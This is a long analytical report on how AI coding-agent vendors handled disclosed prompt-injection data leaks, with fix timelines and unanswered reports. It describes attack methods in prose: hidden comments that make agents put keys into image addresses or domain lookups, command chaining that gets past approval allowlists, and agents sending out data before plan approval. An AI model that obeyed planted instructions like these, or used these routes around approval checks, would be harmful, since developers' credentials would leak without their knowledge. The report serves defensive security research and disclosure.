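# How vendors of AI coding agents handled reports of data leaks

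## How a coding agent leaks data, and who decides whether that is a flaw

A coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits code, runs commands and calls tools on a developer's behalf. Well-known examples are Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Devin. Each is built around a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. The vendor adds tools that turn the model's output into actions, such as opening a file or fetching a web page. An agent needs access to the developer's project to be useful, and projects often contain passwords and access keys. Researchers have shown in several products that an outsider can extract those keys by getting the agent to read text the outsider supplies. Vendors disagree about whether this is a flaw. Some changed their products within days, while others never answered or replied that nothing was broken.

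Suppose a developer downloads an unfamiliar project and asks the agent to explain one of the files. The file contains a comment meant for the agent, with instructions to look up a key in the project's settings and display a picture whose web address contains the key. The agent opens the settings file, which it is allowed to do without asking, and puts the picture's address in its answer. The chat window automatically loads the picture, which sends a request containing the key to a server that belongs to whoever wrote the comment. The key is now in the server's log, and the developer sees an explanation of the file with no sign that anything else happened.

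The planted comment is an indirect prompt injection: the agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads, such as a file, issue or web page. Exfiltration means sending private data to someone who should not have it, and an outbound channel is any feature an agent can use to send data out. The channel in the example is image loading, but a web request or domain-name lookup would also work. A lookup can carry data in the name itself, and it ends at a server the name's owner controls. Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher who writes the blog Embrace the Red, demonstrated almost the same attack on the code editor Cursor. In his post *Cursor IDE*, the image is inside a diagram, and the developer gets no chance to see the data leaving.

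### What a leak needs

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term prompt injection, gives the usual account of the conditions for this kind of theft in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). He writes that an agent is vulnerable when it has access to private data, takes in untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside. All three conditions must be present. Lecture slides from UT Austin give examples for coding agents. Private data includes login keys, access tokens and unreleased source code. Untrusted content includes issue reports, web pages and the code of third-party packages. An agent can send data out by pushing code to a shared repository or commenting on a proposed change.

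Almost everything on those lists is ordinary, which makes the problem hard to avoid. A developer who asks an agent to review a stranger's code has made untrusted content part of the task, so the only option left is to remove one of the other two conditions. The AI Now Institute found the same problem in security work, where an agent that checks third-party code for dangers can be compromised by instructions in that code.

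A model may obey a stranger's comment because, according to Willison, models cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from. The developer's request and the comment in the file reach the model as one sequence of tokens, the small units of text it processes, and nothing in that sequence marks only the request as an instruction. Models also behave slightly differently each time they run, so an instruction that fails once may succeed later.

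Models refuse some of these instructions, and newer ones seem to refuse more. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) describes a public challenge to extract a secret from an email assistant, in which all 6,000 attempts failed. That result deserves some weight, but it concerns a single assistant that was reachable by email and had written rules against this attack. In Rehberger's 2025 tests, described in Embrace the Red's *OpenHands and the Lethal Trifecta*, the model behind the open-source agent OpenHands at first refused to hand over an access token, then revealed it when he rephrased the request. A model's tendency to refuse makes a leak less likely, but the vendor can't guarantee that it will refuse.

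### Whose decision it is

Each step in the chain works as intended. The agent is supposed to read project files, the model works by acting on text, and chat windows load pictures because users want to see them. By contrast, Embrace the Red's *Anthropic Filesystem MCP Server* describes an older kind of flaw, which Rehberger found in a file-access tool from Anthropic, the company behind Claude Code. The user could confine the tool to a named folder, but the tool checked only how a path began, so permission for a folder called "data" also gave access to a neighbouring folder called "data-archived". This was clearly a bug, because the code did not enforce the limit set in the documentation.

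A leak through a coding agent is a flaw in this sense only if it crosses a security boundary, a limit the vendor undertakes to enforce. Claude Code had such a boundary. It showed an approval prompt before running any command that was not on an allowlist of commands it could run without asking. Some commands on the list could look up domain names, so data could leave through those lookups without the user's approval. Devin had unrestricted internet access by default when Rehberger tested it in April 2025, so it is harder to name the limit that a leak from Devin crosses, even though losing a key harms the developer just as much.

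So the vendor defines what counts as a flaw and also decides whether a report meets that definition. Vendors differ in how much of this they put in writing. Piao (2026), in *Abuse risks are often inherent to product features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and sorted them into those that expressly welcome reports of AI vulnerabilities, those that never mention them, and those that exclude them or offer no way to report. If a policy doesn't mention AI vulnerabilities, a researcher finds out whether the vendor considers a leak a flaw by reporting it.

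Rehberger's report on Claude Code went about as smoothly as such reports go, and it shows where each decision lies. By the dates in Embrace the Red's *Claude Code*, he sent it to Anthropic privately on 26 May 2025. What to report, and to whom, was up to him. Next came triage, the vendor's first decision on whether a report is valid, in scope and severe. Anthropic rated the leak 7.1 on CVSS, a formula that scores a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10. The repair was Anthropic's decision too. Rehberger suggested taking the lookup commands off the allowlist, but a researcher can only suggest. On 6 June Anthropic reported the leak fixed. (The date of a repair and the date on which customers receive it can differ. Cursor resolved Rehberger's report on 7 July 2025 and shipped the repair in a version available from 29 July.)

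Both leaks received a CVE, a public identifier for one vulnerability. Vendors do not always assign CVEs themselves. OSV's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists GitHub as the assigner for the flaw in Anthropic's file-access tool. A leak can also be fixed without receiving a CVE. AWS fixed a leak of the same type in its agent Amazon Q Developer and issued an advisory on 7 October 2025 without a CVE, according to *Agentic ProbLLMs* (Rehberger, 2025), the slides of a December 2025 talk. The vendor also decides whether the researcher gets paid, under the rules of its bug bounty, a program that pays for qualifying vulnerability reports.

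After submitting a report, the researcher's main remaining decision is when to publish. Under the convention of coordinated disclosure, researchers report privately first and publish after a fix or after an agreed or customary deadline, commonly 90 days. The security firm depthfirst (2025) gives vendors 90 days to release a fix and publishes if none appears. If the vendor releases a patch, depthfirst holds back the technical details for another 14 days so that users can install it. Rehberger often waited longer than 90 days, and close to five months in the case of OpenHands. The deadline is also the only pressure most researchers can put on vendors, and in August 2025 Rehberger used it on much of the industry at once.

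### The Month of AI Bugs

Rehberger announced the series in Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025). His main aim was to raise awareness of new kinds of vulnerability in AI agents, especially coding agents, and he hoped developers and buyers would start asking vendors whether a given product can be secure at all. The series website, Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), adds a second aim of holding vendors to account when they do not respond. He first had the idea about two years earlier, when OpenAI added plugins to ChatGPT and he saw insecure ones appear very quickly.

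According to the announcement, every coding agent he reviewed had vulnerabilities, and he reported them all to the vendors before publishing. Many vendors fixed theirs quickly, some ignored reports for months, and a few stopped replying. The finding covers only the products that he, a skilled attacker, chose to examine. The series does not measure how often an attack succeeds against ordinary users, and a working demonstration is not evidence that criminals have used the same attack.

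The closing post, Embrace the Red's *Wrap Up*, lists 29 posts, including the finale. The table counts each post once, under the main result given in its title. The only exception is Embrace the Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection*, whose title gives no result. The table puts it under code execution because it shows Devin downloading and running hostile software.

| Main result | Posts | Products |
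|---|---|---|
| Exfiltration | 12 | ChatGPT, Cursor, Devin, OpenHands, Claude Code, Google Jules, Amp, Amazon Q Developer, Windsurf (two posts), deep research agents, Cline |
| Code execution or remote control | 8 | ChatGPT Codex, Amp, Devin, OpenHands, GitHub Copilot, Google Jules, Amazon Q Developer, AWS Kiro |
| Hidden text | 4 | Google Jules, Amp, Amazon Q Developer, Windsurf |
| Other | 5 | Anthropic's file-access tool, Devin, Manus, Windsurf, a demonstration virus |

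Code execution means that the outsider gets the agent to run commands of the outsider's choosing. Hidden text is characters that a screen does not show but a model still reads, so it is more a way to deliver an injection than a result. Ten of the twelve exfiltration posts concern coding agents, and they cover nine products. The other two cover ChatGPT and the deep research agents, which gather material and write reports.

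The count of twelve understates the number of leaks. It leaves out two Embrace the Red posts. In *AI Kill Chain in Action*, Devin opens its machine to the internet and an outsider browses the files. In *Windsurf MCP Integration*, an agent copies a message from a private Slack channel to a public one. Both are listed under "Other" because their titles mention an open port and missing controls. Counting every post in which private data got out would bring the number to at least fourteen. Someone who can run commands on a developer's machine can usually take the keys as well. A single post can also cover several vulnerabilities, as Embrace the Red's *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means* does with leaks through Devin's command line, browser and image display.

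*Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), a conference paper with the same title as Rehberger's talk, summarises the series. It reports over two dozen previously unknown vulnerabilities and describes a recurring pattern, the "AI Kill Chain", in which an injection reaches the agent, the agent uses its legitimate access on the outsider's behalf, and a tool runs without anyone's approval. According to the paper, vendors' responses ranged from rapid fixes with CVEs to late fixes or none. It argues that the industry is getting used to insecure designs while passing the responsibility to users. Because the paper comes from Embrace the Red itself, it does not independently confirm the August findings. "Previously unknown" is also slightly overstated, since the flaw in Anthropic's file-access tool had a public CVE record a month before the post about it.

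### How a report can end

Six outcomes cover nearly all of the answers that researchers have received.

- Fixed: the vendor has released a change after which the reported leak no longer works.
- Partly fixed: a released change closes the leak in some versions or by some routes and leaves others open.
- Unanswered: the vendor has given no decision. An acknowledgement of receipt does not count as one.
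- Declined as intended: the vendor has ruled that the product works as meant and that the report describes no flaw.
- Listed as a known issue: the vendor admits the weakness in public and pays no further rewards for reports of it, whether or not it plans a fix.
- Answered with a warning: the vendor points to a disclaimer or to advice for users and leaves the product as it was.

The last of these is easy to mistake for a fix, because the vendor has replied and may have given sensible advice. When Rehberger showed Anthropic that a web page could make its computer-use agent install hostile software, Anthropic closed the report as "Informative" because it said a disclaimer already covered the risk. A private reply that the vendor already knows about the problem is a different case. Anthropic gave that reply in June 2025 about a flaw in the file-access tool that another researcher, Elad Beber,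 had reported first. Anthropic had not publicly acknowledged the flaw by then, so it was not a known issue in the sense above. Anthropic later fixed it.

One weakness can go through several of these outcomes. Johann Rehberger's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes a leak through image loading, which he reported to OpenAI in April 2023. OpenAI partly fixed it that December, in the web version but not in the iPhone app. In May 2024 Rehberger reported that an injection could plant false memories in ChatGPT. OpenAI closed that report as a model safety issue rather than a security issue, which fits none of the six outcomes very well. A month later he sent a demonstration that combined the two problems into a lasting leak, which OpenAI fixed in September 2024. A status is of little use without its date, since anyone who checked this one in June 2024 would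 have got the wrong idea of how the case ended.

Most of what outsiders know about these exchanges comes from the researcher and gives only one side. It is good evidence of when a report was sent, what replies came back, and whether the demonstration worked at the time. Readers can check some of it against CVE records, release notes, or public tickets like the one Rehberger opened in March 2025 when nobody had triaged his OpenHands report. They can learn little from it about why a vendor acted as it did. In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison (2025) suspected that fixing most of the unfixed leaks would have made the products much less useful. Rehberger thought some vendors did not know how to handle prompt injection, and in Embrace the Red's *Hijacking Windsurf* he mentioned that the company's chief executive and core staff had left. These explanations are all outsiders' guesses. Windsurf acknowledged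 his reports of 30 May 2025 within days, then left his questions unanswered until its chief executive wrote to him during the August series that fixes were under way. Readers cannot tell from Rehberger's account whether that work began before the posts appeared or because of them.

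## Reading a fix: what vendors changed and how long it took

Vendors fixed many of the leaks that researchers reported in the summer of 2025, and six of those fixes are documented well enough to compare. The vendors changed quite different things, so a customer who reads only "fixed" cannot tell whether the vendor removed a feature, whether the agent now asks first, or whether a slightly different attack would still work.

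| Product | Outbound channel | Boundary crossed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Domain-name lookup | Approval prompt for commands | Lookup commands need approval |
| Amazon Q Developer | Domain-name lookup | Approval prompt for commands | Lookup commands need approval |
| Gemini CLI | Web request sent by a command | Approval prompt, by way of the user's own allowlist | Each command in a line needs approval |
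| Cursor | Image inside a diagram | No outside requests without the user's consent | Leak closed in version 1.3, method not described |
| Amp | Image in an answer | No outside requests without the user's consent | Leak closed, method not described |
| GitHub Copilot Chat | Images fetched through GitHub's own relay | Rule that images load only from GitHub's domains | Image display switched off |

### Commands that ran without asking

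Rehberger found the four lookup commands on Claude Code's built-in allowlist by asking Claude to review the list, a check Anthropic could have made before release. MITRE's CVE entry, *Claude Code's Permissive Default Allowlist Enables Unauthorized File Read and Network Exfiltration* (2025), attributes the leak to an overly broad allowlist and lists 1.0.4 as the first safe version. The entry does not detail the change, but that cause is consistent with Rehberger's proposal to remove those commands from the list. GitHub's advisory on the same leak, available as OSV's *GHSA-x5gv-jw7f-j6xj* (2025), adds that a reliable attack requires getting the agent to read untrusted content, which a shorter allowlist does not prevent.

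Amazon Q Developer had nearly the same flaw. Its code classified commands as read-only, modifying or destructive, and it ran many of the read-only ones without approval. Two of these could look up domain names, which changes nothing on the developer's machine but sends the name to someone else's server. Rehberger writes in Embrace the Red's *Amazon Q Developer* that he proposed the same remedy as for Claude Code. AWS adopted it in version 1.24.0 of the plugin's Language Server, which users update by restarting the plugin.

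AWS describes the leak more mildly than Rehberger does. In its bulletin, *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), AWS says that the developer had to accept a suggestion that included the lookup command, and that "metadata" could leak. In Rehberger's demonstration, the developer only asked for an explanation of a file, and a key from the project's settings leaked. AWS and Rehberger agree that the command ran without an approval prompt, and AWS changed that. The difference matters to developers deciding whether to replace their keys, because "metadata" suggests they don't need to.

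When users of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, approved a command, they could add it to an allowlist so that the agent would not ask about it again that session. Tracebit, a company that sells decoy credentials for catching intruders, found that the agent checked new commands against this list too loosely. If a line began with an approved command, the agent would also run a malicious command that came after it, and the display could hide the second command from the user. Tracebit used this to send the user's environment variables, which often include keys, to an outside server.

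Google's fix made the whole command line visible and required approval for each additional program. SC Media's *Google fixes Gemini CLI flaws that risked silent data exfiltration* reports Tracebit's confirmation that the agent now asks about every command in a line, even when the first is on the list. ITPro's *A flaw in Google’s new Gemini CLI tool could’ve allowed hackers to* says instead that users must approve "anything suspicious", which would be a weaker fix because the agent would first have to recognise a suspicious command. Tracebit's account is more reliable because it describes what happened when Tracebit repeated its own attack.

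Of the six leaks, the Gemini CLI one is closest to an ordinary bug, because the user had set a limit and the code failed to enforce it. Tracebit also tested OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude. Neither appeared vulnerable, partly because both analysed commands more carefully. Google could therefore fix the check without inventing a new technique.

### Images that carried data out

MITRE's *Cursor's Mermaid Diagram Tool is Vulnerable to an Arbitrary Image Fetch* (2025) lists version 1.3 as the fix for Cursor's diagram leak but does not describe what Cursor changed. The fix missed some routes for leaking data, which a later MITRE entry, from October 2025, lists as fixed in version 1.7.

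Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph, displayed images from outside sources directly in its answers. Rehberger tested it with a demonstration web page he had built long before, and the attack worked unchanged. In Embrace the Red's *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering Fixed in Amp Code*, he writes that Sourcegraph addressed the problem quickly after he contacted the company on 14 June 2025. He doesn't give the date of the fix, a version number or a description of what changed.

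It is harder to say which boundary these two leaks crossed. Neither product had an approval prompt for images that the attack could bypass, and Rehberger does not cite a written promise to block outside images. He argued that the leaks were flaws because data left without the user's consent. Cursor and Sourcegraph evidently accepted that, so a vendor can treat a leak as a flaw without having published the limit beforehand.

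Copilot Chat, the assistant built into GitHub's website, can use a user's private projects to answer questions. The site tells the browser to refuse images from domains that GitHub does not own, but in June 2025 a researcher at Legit Security found a way around this rule, described in the company's *CamoLeak*. GitHub runs a relay called Camo that fetches outside images for readers so that project pages can display them safely. An attacker could obtain valid Camo addresses in advance for images on their own server, and the order in which Copilot displayed those images then revealed the secret to that server. The attacker's instructions to Copilot were in a hidden comment on a proposed code change, and they affected any user who asked Copilot about that change.

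GitHub switched off images in Copilot Chat completely and reported the leak fixed as of 14 August. According to Petri's *GitHub Copilot Chat Hit by ‘CamoLeak’ Flaw Allowing Silent Data Exfiltration*, GitHub also blocked the use of Camo for this kind of leak. Legit Security mentions only the switching off of images.

### What each kind of fix leaves possible

Switching off images in Copilot Chat closed the channel. This kind of fix is the easiest to reason about, because if the chat displays no images, no image request can carry a key, however persuasive the hidden comment is. The drawback is that even people who had a good use for images lost them. The fix also doesn't stop attacks that need no image. Legit Security had shown one in which the secret travelled in a link for the user to click, and another in which Copilot recommended a hostile software package.

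The fixes for Claude Code, Amazon Q Developer and Gemini CLI rely on an approval prompt, which leaves the channel open but requires a person to approve its use. This works if the person sees the real command, understands it and is still paying attention. Before its fix, Gemini CLI did not meet the first condition, because what users approved was not what the machine went on to run. Whether a prompt appears can also depend on a setting. AWS's bulletin covers a related flaw in Kiro, its other coding tool, that let an injection run commands without approval in both Supervised and Autopilot modes. The fixed version asks for confirmation in Supervised mode, but the bulletin does not announce a new prompt for Autopilot.

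Vendors face steady pressure to remove prompts again, because prompts interrupt people. Anthropic's changelog for Claude Code lists a reduction in "unnecessary tool permission prompts" on 2 June 2025, days after version 1.0.4. In November Anthropic allowed more commands from the version-control tool Git to run without approval, describing them as safe. Those commands may well be safe, but the original four lookup commands were also on a list of safe commands, so this kind of fix works only if the latest version of the list is correct.

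Restricting destinations is a compromise that lets the agent send requests, but only to approved addresses. GitHub had used it in 2024 for an earlier image leak in the code-editor version of Copilot Chat. According to Willison's *GitHub Copilot Chat*, the change blocked images from untrusted domains. This keeps the feature and stops the simplest attack, where the image address points straight to the attacker's server. It fails when an approved address passes data on to someone else, as GitHub's own relay did in CamoLeak. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (Trail of Bits, 2025) lists overly permissive domains on network allowlists among the weaknesses that earlier attacks on coding agents had exploited. It also lists attacks that avoided the user's confirmation by changing the agent's configuration, which is a problem for approval prompts too. To judge a destination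 rule, a customer would need to know what each approved address does with a request, not just who owns it.

None of the six vendors is on record as having fixed its leak by changing the model's behaviour, for instance by training it to refuse. The models did refuse some of Rehberger's requests, but in Claude Code, Amp and Amazon Q Developer the refusals depended on surface features, such as the wording of the request or the reputation of the address, and did not reliably track whether a secret was about to leave. Tracebit had the impression that the models in Codex and Claude resisted its injection better than Gemini did. That resistance has some value, but a vendor can't list it in a release note as a limit that the next version enforces.

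Some changes don't fit these four kinds. Sourcegraph made a second repair to Amp, described in Embrace the Red's *Amp Code*, after Rehberger showed that the agent followed instructions written in invisible characters. That repair works on the incoming text and stops attackers from hiding instructions this way, but it doesn't affect visible instructions. In 2026 Amazon fixed another leak in Amazon Q Developer, in which a file in a downloaded project could expose the user's cloud keys. According to The Next Web's *A single config file in a cloned repository could steal your AWS*, Amazon added an approval step before the agent starts certain add-on programs and restricted which environment variables those programs can see. The restriction is unusual and rather promising because it keeps the add-ons from reading some of the private data, so they can't leak that data through any channel.

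### Why a narrow fix is quick

A vendor can remove four commands from a list, or disable images, by changing a small piece of its own code, and can test the fix by repeating the researcher's demonstration. No comparable edit would stop the model from obeying a stranger's comment. After any of these fixes, the agent may still read the hidden comment, obey it and open the settings file, but its attempt to send the data out fails.

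If a vendor closed every outbound channel, an injection could still damage a project but could not steal a key. But agents use many of those channels to do their work, so vendors tend to close the ones that researchers demonstrate. For example, after separate reports about each, AWS began requiring approval for one group of Amazon Q commands on 17 July 2025 and for the lookup commands twelve days later.

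The same channel also reappears in new products. In 2024, Willison was already listing image leaks in ChatGPT, Google Bard and several other products. In 2026, Rapid7 described one in OpenAI's Codex desktop app for macOS, which fetched outside images automatically. Each vendor's fix protects only its own customers, so the next team to add image display to a chat window has to discover the risk for itself.

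### A security model that is off by default

Google fixed the problem Tracebit reported in Gemini CLI and directed users to sandboxes for protection. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach. On 25 July 2025 the Google team that handles vulnerability reports wrote that the tool's security rests mainly on several layers of sandboxing. Google said that Gemini CLI works with several sandboxing tools and provides ready-made containers, which are packaged environments of this kind. Users who run it without a sandbox see a permanent warning in red text.

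Tracebit agreed that the red warning was on screen throughout its tests, but pointed out that "no sandbox" is the default, so anyone who simply installs Gemini CLI and runs it has none. Without the sandbox, which was Google's central protection, these users relied on the approval prompt, and the prompt was flawed. Users could learn from the red warning that they had no sandbox, but not that approving one command could let another through.

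To its credit, Google fixed the prompt instead of citing the sandbox as a reason to leave it broken. It first rated the report P2 for priority and S4 for severity, then raised the ratings to P1 and S1 before releasing the fix (lower numbers are more serious). Its statement is still a useful guide to how it may judge the next report. A vendor that considers the sandbox its real boundary has grounds to treat a leak that works only without one as less serious. A customer who relies on that boundary has to switch it on and check what it blocks, because a container that holds the keys and has an open internet connection can still leak them. Trail of Bits found that earlier attacks had succeeded through unsafe actions inside sandboxes.

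### Three ways to count the days

How long a fix took depends on whether the count stops when the vendor tells the researcher that the leak is fixed, when ordinary users can get the repaired version, or when a public notice discloses the leak. The table counts from the day the researcher reported the leak. It leaves out Amp, whose repair has no published date.

| Product | Reported (2025) | Days until vendor called it fixed | Days until users could get it | Days until public notice |
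|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 26 May | 11 | 2 to 11 | 82 (CVE) |
| Cursor | 30 June | 7 | 29 | 32 (CVE) |
| Amazon Q Developer | 5 July | No date | 24 | 94 (AWS bulletin) |
| Gemini CLI | 27 June | No date | 28 | 31 (Tracebit's post) |
| GitHub Copilot Chat | June, day unknown | 45 to 74 | 45 to 74 | 100 to 129 (Legit Security's post) |

Cursor is ahead of Claude Code on the first count, at 7 days to 11. On the second, it is far behind Claude Code and ranks fourth of the five, just behind Gemini CLI. On the third, it is well ahead again. Either vendor can therefore be made to look better or worse by citing only one count.

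The first two counts differ for Cursor because it held the finished repair for its next major version, which left most users exposed for another 22 days. A few may have got the repair sooner, since a user's bug report on Cursor's forum, *Something changed since last update*, shows a copy of version 1.3.0 built on 23 July, six days before the general release. GitHub had no such gap with Copilot Chat because it runs the service on its own website, where one change reaches everybody.

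Anthropic reported on 6 June that it had fixed the leak in Claude Code. However, the CVE record lists 1.0.4 as the fixed version, and Anthropic's changelog dates that version to 28 May, two days after Rehberger's report. Anthropic may have released the fix on 28 May and taken nine more days to confirm it. The changelog may also be slightly inaccurate, since seventeen of its oldest entries share a single date. Either way, Claude Code users could get the fix sooner than Cursor users. Most received it through automatic updates, and Anthropic later forced everyone on versions older than 1.0.24 to update.

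The third count depends mostly on a vendor's publishing habits and its agreement with the researcher. GitHub, which assigned both CVEs, reserved Cursor's number on 16 July, before the repaired version was generally available, and published the record three days after the release. It reserved Claude Code's number on 12 August, well into the Month of AI Bugs and more than two months after Anthropic had called the leak fixed. AWS took longer still. When Rehberger wrote his August post, he did not know which version contained the repair, and he had the impression from talking to Amazon that it planned neither a CVE nor an advisory. AWS's bulletin of 7 October supplied the version number and opened by acknowledging his posts. AWS's *CVE-2026-18655* (2026) shows that by August 2026 the company was issuing both a bulletin and a CVE for a comparable credential leak in another of its tools. Although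 this is only one case, it is a clear improvement on how AWS responded to Rehberger.

A late notice matters even if every user already has the fix, because a key that leaked in May keeps working until somebody replaces it. Claude Code users had no official notice to prompt them to do that until August. Release notes would not have helped much. Anthropic's changelog for version 1.0.4 lists a single change, to the handling of tool errors. Cursor's short announcement of version 1.3 covers a shared terminal and faster edits, among other things, but does not mention the leak. The notes for Gemini CLI's fixed version, as copied by NewReleases, list more than a hundred items, and the fix is probably the one called "Safer Shell command Execution".

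A public notice can mislead customers by giving the wrong CVE number. Legit Security published CamoLeak on 8 October 2025, a date Nudge Security's timeline also gives, in a post that cites no CVE. VPN Central's *Hackers exploited GitHub Copilot flaw to exfiltrate sensitive data from private repositories* labels the leak CVE-2025-59145. MITRE's record for that number, *color-name@2.0.1 contains malware after npm account takeover* (2025), describes a hijacked software package. A customer who searched for the number would end up checking for a package unrelated to Copilot.

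The measured time to a fix depends on which starting date is used, as well as which finishing date. Rehberger first wrote to AWS on 5 July at an email address he had found on the product's GitHub page. AWS sent him to its reporting program on the platform HackerOne, but the program didn't cover AWS's AI products, and adding them took a few more days. A vendor that starts counting when a report enters its official system would get a shorter time than the researcher does.

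For most of Google's 28 days, Tracebit's report kept its original low rating. On 23 July, day 26, Google raised the rating and passed the report to the product team, and the fix came out two days later. Work on the fix may have started earlier, so it may have taken longer than two days to write, but the timing suggests that triage caused more of the delay than programming did. Several other people independently found at least the faulty command check during that month, so the flaw did not stay obscure despite its low rating.

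Which count to use depends on how a team gets its software. If the agent updates itself, the second count is the period of exposure. If a company approves each version before staff may install it, the fix goes unused until someone has a reason to upgrade, and the public notice is often that reason. For such a company, Amazon Q Developer's leak could have stayed open for 94 days, even though AWS had released the fix on day 24.

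## Recognising reports that were left open

When Rehberger published in August 2025, none of the vendors of Devin, Google Jules, Windsurf, OpenHands and Cline had announced a fix for the leaks he had reported, so the time from report to repair can't be calculated. Cognition, which makes Devin, had stopped answering him. Windsurf told another research team that the bug was in a queue. Google had changed Jules in a way that helped against some attacks but did not address the leak. When a vendor replies, others can check its claim later, but when it says nothing, customers can't tell whether anyone is working on the problem.

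### Devin: an acknowledgement, then silence

Rehberger reported the leaks to Cognition on 6 April 2025, and the company acknowledged his report within a few days. He then asked about the status of the leaks, when they would be fixed and how to coordinate disclosure. According to Embrace the Red, he got no answer. He published his three posts on Devin on 6, 7 and 8 August, according to Willison's list. The first appeared 122 days after his report.

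Devin could leak data through its command line, its browser, images in the chat and an open port, so "is it fixed?" is too vague a question to ask Cognition. In one of the tests in Embrace the Red, Devin pasted access tokens for Slack and Jira into an outsider's website. Rehberger recommended blocking internet access by default and no longer displaying images from untrusted addresses in the chat. Cognition would have needed both changes, because the chat images are loaded by the user's own browser, which a block on Devin's machine doesn't affect.

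In one failed attempt to leak data, Rehberger had Devin post a link containing a secret to Slack. He expected Slack to leak the secret by fetching the link for a preview, but nothing leaked until he clicked the link himself. He concluded that Cognition must have disabled previews for Devin's messages. If so, someone at Cognition had already considered this kind of leak, and ignorance is a less likely explanation for the company's silence.

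Rehberger ran the tests in April and doesn't report repeating them in August. His posts are good evidence that Cognition left the report unanswered, but weaker evidence that every channel still worked when he published.

### OpenHands and Cline: nobody sorting the reports

OpenHands and Cline are open-source projects, and Rehberger reported to both through the private security form on their GitHub pages. He sent the OpenHands report on 13 March 2025, asked again a week later and heard nothing. After he opened a public ticket on 30 March, the project confirmed that someone would look at the report. He had planned to present the leak and its fix in a conference keynote the next day, but dropped that part because there was no fix. The project didn't reply to a question he sent on 18 June. On 10 July he told the project that he would publish in August, and he published on 9 August, 149 days after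 his report. The project replied that day, though he acknowledges in Embrace the Red that an email he had sent the day before may have prompted the reply.

Embrace The Red's *Cline* describes a more misleading case. Rehberger reported an image leak and other flaws on 29 May 2025, and nobody seemed to triage them. After 35 days he opened an ordinary public ticket to point out that nobody was looking at security reports. Cline closed the ticket the same day. No triage or discussion of a fix followed, and the leak was still open when he published, more than 90 days after his report. Someone who found the ticket in Cline's tracker could mistake the same-day closure for a prompt response. Closing a ticket doesn't change the product, so the sign of a fix is an accompanying code change or release.

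Cline users could partly protect themselves by making the agent ask before it read files, which limits what an injection can collect. This doesn't protect a key already in the conversation, since the chat window would still load the image.

### Windsurf: replies without a decision

Three research teams reported leaks in the code editor Windsurf in the summer of 2025 and got different responses. Rehberger's report of 30 May got an acknowledgement and then nothing until August. Tenable's *Windsurf Prompt Injection via Filename* (2025) records a correspondence. Tenable, a security company, wrote on 15 July and again on 23 July, when Windsurf answered and agreed to continue by email. On 18 August Windsurf said the bug was in its "bug priority queue". On 5 September it said it was still thinking through a solution and believed some existing mitigations helped. It never gave a date for a fix, and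 none was available when Tenable published on 14 October.

HiddenLayer's *Data Exfiltration from Tool-Assisted Setup* (2025) covers much the same weeks. HiddenLayer, another security company, emailed Windsurf on 1 August about a leak through the agent's web access, the same route as in the leak Tenable reported. It followed up on 14 August, had still heard nothing on 18 September, and published on 17 October. So Windsurf was discussing one team's report while ignoring another team's report of a very similar leak. A vendor that does not respond to one report may therefore still know about the problem.

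Windsurf's answers to Tenable amount to a delay. Windsurf accepted that there was something to solve but gave no decision, date or version number. The answers aren't a partial repair either, because the mitigation Windsurf had in mind, Workspace Trust, already existed. This feature of the editor that Windsurf builds on asks users whether they trust whoever wrote the files in a folder they are opening. If they say no, the AI chat is unavailable. Tenable objected that the product then no longer works as a coding assistant, which seems right. A developer who wants the agent's help with a stranger's code has to answer yes, and then has no protection. HiddenLayer's attack also worked with automatic execution switched off, a setting that a cautious user might well rely on.

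Tenable scored the leak it found 4.6 out of 10, and HiddenLayer scored its own finding 7.5, using a different version of the CVSS formula. A vendor that handles reports in order of score would put HiddenLayer's near the top of its queue and make Tenable's wait.

Embrace The Red's *Windsurf* reports that the agent could save notes to its long-term memory without asking, so an injection could make the leak persist, as in ChatGPT. A user who had encountered such an injection would need to delete the stored note as well as install the fix once it was released.

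### Jules: a safeguard that came too late in the sequence

Jules, Google's coding agent, works on a task largely unattended. A main agent studies the task and proposes a plan. When the user approves the plan, worker agents carry it out with more powerful tools, such as the ability to run commands. Rehberger thought this was a good design because a suspicious step might show up in the plan.

The main agent could leak data without the worker agents. It has to read the task to write a plan, and the task may be an issue that a stranger wrote. It could also fetch web pages and display images, both of which can send data out. Embrace The Red's *Google Jules* describes a test in which the main agent read a hostile issue, followed its instructions, opened a source file and sent the contents out through a web request, all before it had proposed anything for the user to approve. Rehberger suggested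 that Jules list every outside address in the plan and contact no others.

The approval step was also weak, because Jules approved its own plan if the user did nothing for 20 or 30 seconds (Rehberger's posts differ). Google later raised the wait to two minutes. According to Embrace The Red's *Jules Zombie Agent*, Jules asked for approval only at the start of a session and ran later tasks without a new plan. The longer wait helps against an attack that is visible in the plan, but not against a leak that finishes earlier. A customer who saw the change in a list of updates therefore shouldn't count it as a fix for the leak.

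Rehberger reported the leak on 21 May 2025 and published on 13 August. By then Jules had left beta, and he wrote that the weaknesses "have not been entirely mitigated as far as I can tell". That could mean a partial fix, but he doesn't name anything that Google had fixed. Google had asked to see his posts in advance and received them the week before, but he had heard nothing about the status when he published.

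An accepted report doesn't always lead to a fix, as a related weakness shows. Google's Gemini models, which Jules runs on, follow instructions written in invisible characters. Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* dates the first report to 22 February 2024, when Google accepted it as a valid bug and passed it to the product team. Rehberger used the weakness against Jules on 15 August 2025. In the December 2025 slides of *Agentic ProbLLMs*, he writes that Google still hadn't addressed it in the model, so every product built on Gemini has to filter out the characters itself.

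### Why a vendor may not answer

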